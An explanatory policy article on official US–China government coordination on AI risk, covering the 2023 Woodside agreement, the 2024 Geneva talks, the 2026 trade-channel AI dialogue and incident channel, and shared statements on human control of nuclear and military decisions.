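# Official US–China government coordination on AI risk

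## The Woodside agreement and the case for coordinating

Official coordination between the United States and China on the risks of artificial intelligence began on 15 November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI. The two countries build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each sees AI as critical to its contest with the other, so they have reasons both to talk and to hold back. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until 2026, when President Donald Trump and Xi resumed discussing AI over three summits. At the latest, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum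 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### Two accounts of one meeting

After Woodside, each government published a readout, a nonbinding summary that one side writes alone. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) devotes one sentence to AI, which says both presidents saw a need for government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentions AI four times, always in a list of areas for cooperation, next to items such as climate change or the drug trade. It does not mention AI's risks or safety. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the agreement to establish talks and gives no further detail.

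The American text stated a purpose for the talks, while the Chinese text named only their subject, which left room for other issues. In the same Chinese readout, Xi objects that American export controls (the rules that limit which advanced chips and chip-making tools China may buy or use), investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Six months later, in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

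Neither readout specified an agenda, a date or the rank of the officials. The presidents were more specific about other matters that afternoon, agreeing to a working group on counternarcotics and naming the military talks they would resume. The next day, in the AI section of *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Matt Sheehan called the AI agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that it was not even settled who would speak for China. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the country's AI rules, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had just led China's delegation to the British AI Safety Summit.

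### What forms coordination can take

The weakest form is unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II. Scholars, former officials or company staff meet, but their discussions bind nobody. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it helped prepare for the Geneva meeting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Government talks, like the Geneva meeting, are between people who represent their states, though they need not agree on anything. In a shared statement, such as the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, both leaders affirm a position with no treaty, inspection or penalty to enforce it.

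A notification arrangement goes further, because it has to work in a crisis. The two sides agree on a channel for telling each other about dangerous events, and each expects the other to use it. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on one for serious AI incidents. The strongest form is a verified agreement, which limits what a state may do and gives the other side some means of checking. No such agreement exists for AI, so the example here is from arms control. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater, where each side could detect them from a distance.

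That treaty and the US–Soviet Hotline Agreement of the same year came nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before the crisis. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, emphasizes this timing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that China's leaders have no comparable memory to make them willing to reach an agreement.

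The two governments have also supported each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China was one of them, according to The Independent's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In July China led a resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. ABC News reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary and thanked the Americans for their part. The two governments could support each other here because the resolutions required almost nothing of them. Both are non-binding, and the Chinese one, which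 BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as "largely symbolic", leaves out military uses, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted.

### The case, and the objections to it

The argument for doing more than this is older than Woodside. In its 2022 review of China-related work, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, a careers organisation held that managing AI safely "may require unprecedented international coordination" and that US–China coordination would take deliberate effort, though it did not single out government talks. Applied to official contact, the case has four premises:

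1. Some AI harms cross borders, whoever built the model.
2. Neither state can prevent those harms alone.
3. Official contact can change what the other side knows or does.
4. The gain from contact exceeds the cost.

The evidence of cross-border harm has grown. Singer argues that people can misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophe anywhere. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Imran Khalid notes that recent incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems involved an American company's agents and no Chinese model or laboratory. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of Chinese views by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

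McGuire would answer that this emphasizes the wrong risks, because the largest threat to the United States may soon be China itself, through AI-enabled cyberattacks and military and intelligence operations, and because Beijing worries far more about falling behind than about terrorists using AI. That may well be right, and it limits how much of the problem the two governments share. But the case for coordinating assumes only that some harms are common to both countries, and McGuire accepts that a biological weapon built with AI by a non-state group could be catastrophic for either.

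Open-source models make it difficult for one state to deal with such harms by itself. Anyone can download and alter them without the developer's knowledge, and nearly all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. American rules for American companies do not cover those models. Countries will also tend to take too few precautions, as 80,000 Hours explains, because a country that takes them bears the whole burden, including slower progress, but gets only part of the benefit.

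The opposing view is that a big enough American lead would reduce AI risk more than coordination would. McGuire put the lead at eight months and thought that tighter export controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the AI company Anthropic made a related argument in May 2026, that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. On this argument a two-year lead is worth having, but it only postpones the day when a Chinese model has a given dangerous ability, and if that model is open source, everyone gets it. McGuire accepts that cooperation is necessary in the long run and wants the lead partly as leverage, so that China would bargain seriously later. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA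 Group, doubts that this sequence would work and expects that a public strategy of denying China technology would make technical talks on safety harder.

The third premise, that contact changes something, is where I the sceptics have most to work with.

Sheehan argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that talks can correct each country's false assumptions about the other, even without trust. When leaders lack information about the other country's testing and safeguards, they assume it has dropped all caution in order to win. American officials can't rely on a Chinese statement that a risk is taken "very seriously", but after some hours of detailed discussion they can usually tell whether the other side has thought about the risk and worked on it. Former US officials made a similar point to Chow in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*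 (2026), saying that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Critics say coordination offers prestige without substance. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify are unlikely to constrain China. He wanted to judge summits by what China carries out, not by the number of announcements. McGuire thinks any agreement would be impossible to verify at present. Even talks backed by both presidents may not last, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, because no single US institution is responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy on AI risk, and China has a parallel problem.

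The nuclear statement is the obvious test of the premise, but interpretations differ. Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing it. MacCarthy and Schonander say that neither government's policy depended on the other's. In their account, each already thought the restraint wise, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If that is correct, contact produced a public statement but no change in conduct. The premise is therefore much safer when applied to what the other side knows than to what it does.

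Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Blumenthal's concern has a technical basis, since working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Singer would therefore withhold some information, such as the methods testers use to make models disclose sensitive data, and specialist biological knowledge. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody has shown that negotiators could measure these effects, but where the balance is doubtful they can limit talks to general approaches to testing.

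Another risk is that China uses the talks to win relief from export controls, as McGuire believes it tried to do in Geneva. The usual answer is to keep chips off the agenda, which both supporters and critics of the controls propose. McGuire wants them tightened, while MacCarthy calls them "a policy of the past" in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026). Washington has kept the two issues separate so far. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the September 2026 proposal left out the controls, and Washington tightened them just before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing suspects that the United States could use the talks against it. A social media account with links to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become one more way to contain China, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety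 Deal With China* (Thorbecke 2026).

In September 2026 Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The concern that guardrails would slow the United States down is a serious objection to a binding limit on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but a weak objection to exchanging testing methods, which would not require any American company to build more slowly. Such an exchange also offers less, however, and Sheehan admits that it might not be enough.

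### How narrow the talks should be

Most of the 2026 proposals are intended to be narrow enough to withstand these objections. They differ in what they would cover and what they are supposed to lead to.

| Proposal | What the talks would cover | Where they should lead |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks, weapons misuse and dangerous unreliability, as technical problems | A regular exchange of practices, with no bargaining |
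| Singer | Tests for extreme risks | Better testing in both countries |
| Xiao Qian | Evaluation methods, scenario exercises, terminology, incident communication | Cooperation on narrow issues where interests overlap |
| Triolo | Red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft | A mechanism for managing crises |
| McGuire | Safety only, alongside much tighter export controls | A constraining agreement later, once the US lead has grown |
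| Sebastian Mallaby, Council on Foreign Relations | Safety and export controls together | A safety pact in exchange for looser controls |

Sheehan calls the modest end of this range "AI safety in parallel": each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and contact helps both do it better. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the idea and contrast it with McGuire's position, which they take to be a call for something like an arms-control negotiation. This overstates the disagreement, because McGuire advised Trump not to seek a safety agreement in Beijing, only to create the conditions for one, and agrees with them that the dialogue should be narrow. They mainly disagree about what should happen outside the dialogue, and whether pressure there would make China more or less willing to reach a serious agreement.

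Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would focus coordination on high-risk issues such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems, but insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would also include employment, climate and public health.

The American plan was fairly modest. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to set up the direct channel for serious incidents.

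## Government talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The two governments had tried once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, to hold an exchange like the one Bessent described. It produced no joint result, and officials did not hold AI talks again until 20 September 2026, in New York. By then, tariff negotiators had taken over the subject from diplomats and security officials.

### Geneva, May 2024

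Before the meeting, the White House said only that the two sides would exchange views on how each government understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The delegation included officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's central foreign-affairs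 office.

The next day Adrienne Watson (2024), the council's spokesperson, called the discussion "candid and constructive" in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* and added that the Americans had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". She did not explain what misuse she meant, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Yang's department published its own readout on WeChat, which the website Geopolitechs translated. The Chinese side reported taking "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. Neither government's account mentioned the other's complaint.

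The two governments also differed on who should lead global rulemaking. China wanted the United Nations in charge, which Keaten and Chan thought could sideline the United States. Watson wrote of building a global consensus around "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems. According to the Chinese readout, both sides recognized that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed at Woodside. The talks produced no joint document, and Geopolitechs summed up the day as "no agreement or material outcome".

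The usual explanation for this is the mismatch between technical experts and foreign-policy officials that Singer described. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and say the mismatch made the discussion drift into politics and trade. The published delegation lists only partly support this explanation. Chhabra and Center held policy posts, and four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology, industry or planning. The lists name institutions rather than individuals, so the Chinese bodies may still have sent generalists. But the American delegation also included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so if the Chinese delegation wanted to complain about the controls, it could do so to the department responsible.

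Singer's second point, that the two sides expected different conversations, explains more. If Yang was told to press for looser controls, a few more engineers in his delegation would not have changed the result. Singer also thinks the Americans were largely alone in 2024 in taking the most extreme risks seriously. Since then the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. That is a reason to expect better talks now, whoever attends. MacCarthy and Schonander's further claim that the meeting focused on military uses of AI is harder to accept, because neither government's readout mentions military uses.

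The Geneva talks roughly achieved their announced purpose, an exchange of views. The larger failure was that nothing came after them. Neither readout mentions a second round. Watson came closest by affirming the need for "open lines of communication", but she named no working group, contact person or date. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November, but their officials held no further AI round before Biden left office in January 2025. Most likely, this was because neither side was obliged to come back and China had won no relief from the controls. At the time of the Geneva talks, the American team had only eight months left in government.

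### The gap, and what ended it

Under Trump, trade became the main subject of talks between the two governments. In May 2025, they named Vice Premier He Lifeng as lead negotiator for China, and Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*. The same three men discussed AI in September 2026.

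When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the American account was again about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip makers. The two presidents may still have discussed AI, but the meeting led to no AI talks between their governments.

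The trade negotiators did, however, discuss export controls. At Kuala Lumpur that month they agreed to suspend a set of measures until 10 November 2026, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). One was an American rule that extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms already on a US list. China suspended countermeasures in return. So by the end of 2025 the two sides had bargained over at least one export control, in the same talks that would later cover AI.

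MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of AI diplomacy to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems, but it included no Chinese institution, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Bessent was meanwhile warning that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Washington now had a concrete danger to discuss with Beijing, which had learned of a capability it could not examine.

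### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026, exactly two years after the Geneva talks. Before the meeting, a Chinese spokesperson said only that the two sides were in contact about the visit and had nothing to announce on AI. An account from Fudan University took this as a sign that diplomats were working on it. On 19 May another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

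The American fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, and calls two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. The White House had been more explicit about AI than Beijing at Woodside, but this time Beijing was more explicit. Bessent had spoken of setting up "a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups, so the omission does not mean that Washington disputed the agreement. But he described a security measure, while Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

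At that stage AI seemed to fall outside the remit of the new trade bodies. The Board of Trade handles "non-sensitive goods", and Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, who compares the two governments' accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, took the phrase to mean that AI, advanced chips and export controls would be excluded. In July, however, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the AI talks too. The Washington Examiner, which relayed the report in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), described the talks as the first under the Trump administration. Triolo expected little from a first meeting beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Despite a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership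 body, it sent its trade negotiator, He Lifeng.

The meeting differed from the Geneva talks in almost every respect. It took place at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House.

| | Geneva, 14 May 2024 | New York, 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At the table | Chhabra and Center; Yang Tao | Bessent and Greer; He Lifeng |
| Agenda | AI risk, safety and governance | Tariff cuts, the new boards, the trade truce and AI |
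| US account | Views exchanged on safety; complaint about Chinese misuse | A successful meeting on trade and AI; few details |
| Chinese account | Views exchanged on risks; protest at US restrictions | A trade meeting, with one closing line on AI |
| What followed | No second round | Within a week, a standing AI dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel |

Xinhua's *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) ends with the sentence "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Bessent told reporters that the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no further details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Neither report shows how long the two sides spent on AI or what they said about it.

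### Why China called it the first

On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", a series of trade talks that had just reached its eighth round. China Daily's report on the same briefing describes the Geneva talks as the first AI dialogue between the two governments. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) leaves out the reference to the trade mechanism and can be read as saying that there was no earlier dialogue.

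Discussing AI within the trade talks has some advantages. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary have far more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, and can take a proposal straight to their presidents. Both governments also have a reason to continue the talks whatever happens on AI, because neither can put off negotiating tariffs for long. In Geneva, AI was the whole agenda, so when the discussion disappointed, the delegations had no other reason to meet again.

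The disadvantage is that the same people now negotiate AI and trade, which most American proposals would have kept separate. One item in New York was whether to extend the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, including its suspension of the ownership rule. The negotiators can still decline to trade safety for chips, but they must rely on their own discipline to keep the subjects apart, and a breakdown over tariffs could now end the AI talks too.

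There is also no evidence that the move fixed what critics thought had gone wrong in Geneva. In July MacCarthy and Schonander urged both governments to pair senior officials with specialists, and cited Triolo's warning that political rank helps only if experts in cyber operations and AI are also in the room. The accounts of the New York talks mention two cabinet-level Americans and a vice premier but no technical agencies, whereas the Geneva readouts listed several.

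### One dialogue with two names

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the American claim that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

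Otherwise the two texts nearly match. In both, the stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and both include an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. The close wording suggests that officials negotiated the sentence, which they did not manage after Woodside or Geneva. The word "benefits" goes beyond the American text of 2023 and leaves China room to raise development and access to technology.

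The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". Both called it the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted New York as the first. Two days later, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

No known public record shows that the November round took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI and mentions no other AI meeting. The same day,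 China's Commerce Ministry disclosed that the Board of Trade had held its inaugural meeting by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials publicized that call, so their silence about an AI round probably means there wasn't one, although specialists may have met quietly.

The promised exchange may instead have been the Shenzhen meeting itself. Yonhap had suggested in September that the phrase referred to the leaders' meeting there. If so, the two sides kept to their timetable, but the presidents had one hour and also had to discuss Iran, Taiwan and farm exports, which left little time for the detailed exchange about testing that Sheehan and Singer had in mind.

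### Regulation and chips

In Shenzhen, the leaders publicly differed on how much governments should do. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, Xi had called for AI cooperation before Trump arrived, and in the meeting he asked for stronger "communication and coordination" against safety risks.

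These positions are closer than they sound. Communication about risks requires no new law in either country, and Trump could agree to all of it without regulating an American company. His stance matters more for anything beyond that, such as common limits on what developers may release. The "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported would fall in between, but the Chinese readout does not mention them. Until one of the governments publishes what the guardrails contain, it is safer to treat them as an intention. Trump also said that he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence, but he did not define the term.

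Export controls were the more immediate source of friction. Washington tightened them just before the summit. Around the same time, Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip maker Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, which made any concession on chips harder to defend at home. American restrictions had also spread from chips to AI models. In June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 limited to approved American users. The Washington Examiner reported that by July officials were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

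China therefore had more to protest about than in 2024, yet its published accounts of the meetings in New York, Washington and Shenzhen contain no complaint about AI restrictions like the one from Geneva. One possible reason is that Beijing can now raise the issue when discussing trade, so it has less need to do so when discussing AI. According to Global Times, He Lifeng had raised recent American trade curbs with Bessent in a video call in July. That would be an unexpected benefit of handling both subjects in one channel, though China may equally have stayed silent because Xi wanted friendly summits.

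The two leaders met despite the friction, but it may affect which subjects advance first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want quick results to build trust. So far, the Board of Trade has met and its agricultural working group is due to meet next, while the AI dialogue has no announced date. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, about four weeks before the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

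## Human control of nuclear and military decisions

The most specific agreement Biden and Xi reached on AI was one sentence about nuclear weapons. At their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. Nothing enforces this shared statement, so its effect depends almost entirely on its wording.

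Both governments put the sentence in their paragraph on AI, although it does not mention AI itself. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

### The Chinese versions

China published two English accounts on the morning of 17 November. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but says the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, not that they "affirmed" it. It omits the American text's statements that the presidents saw a need to address AI's risks and make it safer, and that they wanted military AI developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". Less than four hours later, a spokesperson's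 account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included both statements and used "affirmed". If the omissions reflected a disagreement, it had been resolved by then. A Chinese newspaper still printed the shorter version the next day.

The change of verb probably means nothing. The Chinese-language readout, *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024), has no word for "stressed" and reports the presidents' view that human control should continue. Its phrasing is slightly ambiguous and could mean either that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision to let humans control their use. Both of the ministry's English texts have the first meaning, as does the American text.

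### What was new

The United States had already made a broader version of this promise on its own. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, said that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

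China had long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but it had not matched the American promise on human control. In September 2024 it declined to endorse the document from a Seoul conference on military AI that called for human control over nuclear use. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

None of this shows that China wanted machines to launch its missiles. It may have objected to something else in the Seoul document, and it generally avoids nuclear negotiations with Washington because its arsenal is much smaller. In Lima, China agreed to state the principle jointly with the United States. It was China's first such statement, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed, he said only, "We did not have this agreement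 at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The American promise of 2022 covered the steps that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out, while the joint sentence from Lima covers only the decision. The United States may have accepted the narrower wording to reach agreement with China.

### Three meanings of human control

Two years later "human control" was again a theme of the summits, but the phrase now referred to other things as well.

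| Occasion | What humans should control | Who has said so |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in their readouts |
| The White House, 24 September 2026 | The development of AI in general | Xi |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Major military action, or possibly any military decision | Bessent, who attributes it to both presidents |

At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure "the development of AI is always under human control" (*'Under human control'*, The Business Times, 2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen, Xi used slightly different wording, saying that AI itself should always remain under human control.

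Xi's principle is the broadest of the three and the hardest to apply, because it does not specify any decision or who should make it. It also does not imply the other two. A government could supervise its AI laboratories closely and still build a weapon that selects its own targets, or it could keep officers in charge of every missile while a company lost control of an AI model.

The military understanding comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major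 military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A rule requiring human control of "any" military decision would be much broader than one covering only "major" decisions. Warships carry defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew might react too slowly, and the broader rule would seem to require a person there too. Neither president is likely to have meant to give up automatic firing. Bessent also used "major" twice, including when he summed up what both sides accept, so the narrower reading is more plausible. He did not define the word, which could refer to the size of the force, the number of likely deaths or the importance of the target.

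Even on the narrower reading, the Shenzhen wording covers more kinds of action than the Lima sentence but requires less of the human. Bessent spoke of humans being involved rather than of human control, as the presidents had in Lima, and a person can be involved in an operation without being able to stop it.

China has not publicly confirmed his account. Xinhua's report on the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing on military decisions. Trump's reported comments were also general. He said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At a news conference the next day, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards and added "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Shen and Wang's *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive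 momentum in ties* (2026). His remark about safeguards suggests that some of the work was still to come.

Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, so he was in a position to know what the presidents discussed, but as Treasury secretary he has no authority over the armed forces. Human involvement may be one of the "minimum guardrails" reported from the summit. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Beijing has not yet confirmed the understanding, so it is best treated as one government's description of a conversation.

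### Four cases the Lima sentence has to handle

Neither government has published an interpretation of the Lima sentence, so what it covers has to be worked out from its words.

The Lima sentence does not cover false alarms from an AI warning system, because the leader still decides whether to launch, even if the alarm is the only reason to do so. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because an attack with so few missiles made little sense to him. An AI system that combined data from many sensors might give fewer false alarms, but an officer might find it harder to see why a particular alarm was wrong. The American promise of 2022 does cover such warnings, since they are critical to informing the decision to launch.

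If an AI system recommended a nuclear launch and an officer approved it within minutes, that would literally satisfy the sentence on human control, because a human approved the launch. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but a president would also have only minutes to decide. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Detecting and assessing the launch takes part of that time, and the order to retaliate must reach the missile crews before the attack does. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

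Six minutes is long enough for a leader to check the system's confidence level, but not to find out how it reached its conclusion or have analysts go through the original data. The leader could refuse, but would have little basis except instinct. The two governments have not defined "control", so it is unclear whether this still counts. A reasonable definition would require that the person have information from outside the AI system and a real option to wait. Waiting is easier for a country that is confident its weapons would survive a first strike, so the time available depends on military plans as well as physics.

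**A system is set in advance to retaliate if the commanders are killed.** The sentence has the most effect in this case, though its application is open to dispute. A defender of such a system could say that humans made the decision when they switched it on. But they made it before knowing whether an attack would come, and once they were dead nobody could reverse it. If control means being able to say no when the weapons are about to be used, the sentence rules out the system, with or without AI, because a human must decide. A plan that passes authority to surviving officers would be acceptable. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built for this situation, reportedly left the last step to a crew in a bunker.

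**An AI-directed conventional strike disables nuclear command.** The Lima sentence does not apply, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon. Yet this may be one of the likelier ways for AI to contribute to a nuclear war. A country that suddenly lost contact with its nuclear forces could conclude that a nuclear attack was about to follow, and the AI system might not have identified the target's nuclear role. The only relevant wording from Lima is about developing military AI prudently, which does not forbid anything in particular. The Shenzhen understanding, if it holds, would add some protection, because a human would have to be involved in launching a major operation. It would add less protection against a small attack that nobody had classed as major, such as one using a few drones or a cyber operation against a communications link.

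The sentence clearly rules out letting a machine decide by itself to launch and probably rules out automatic retaliation, but it does not address the other cases.

### Whether the statement is worth having

An obvious criticism is that neither side gave anything up. Sullivan said in Lima that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander's view that both governments already thought the restraint wise also supports this criticism. Bessent similarly acknowledged that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead.

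Neither side could detect a violation by the other, a problem the 1963 test ban did not face. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. The evidence is in software and procedures that are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets, and even an inspector who saw the software could not be sure it would be the same a week later.

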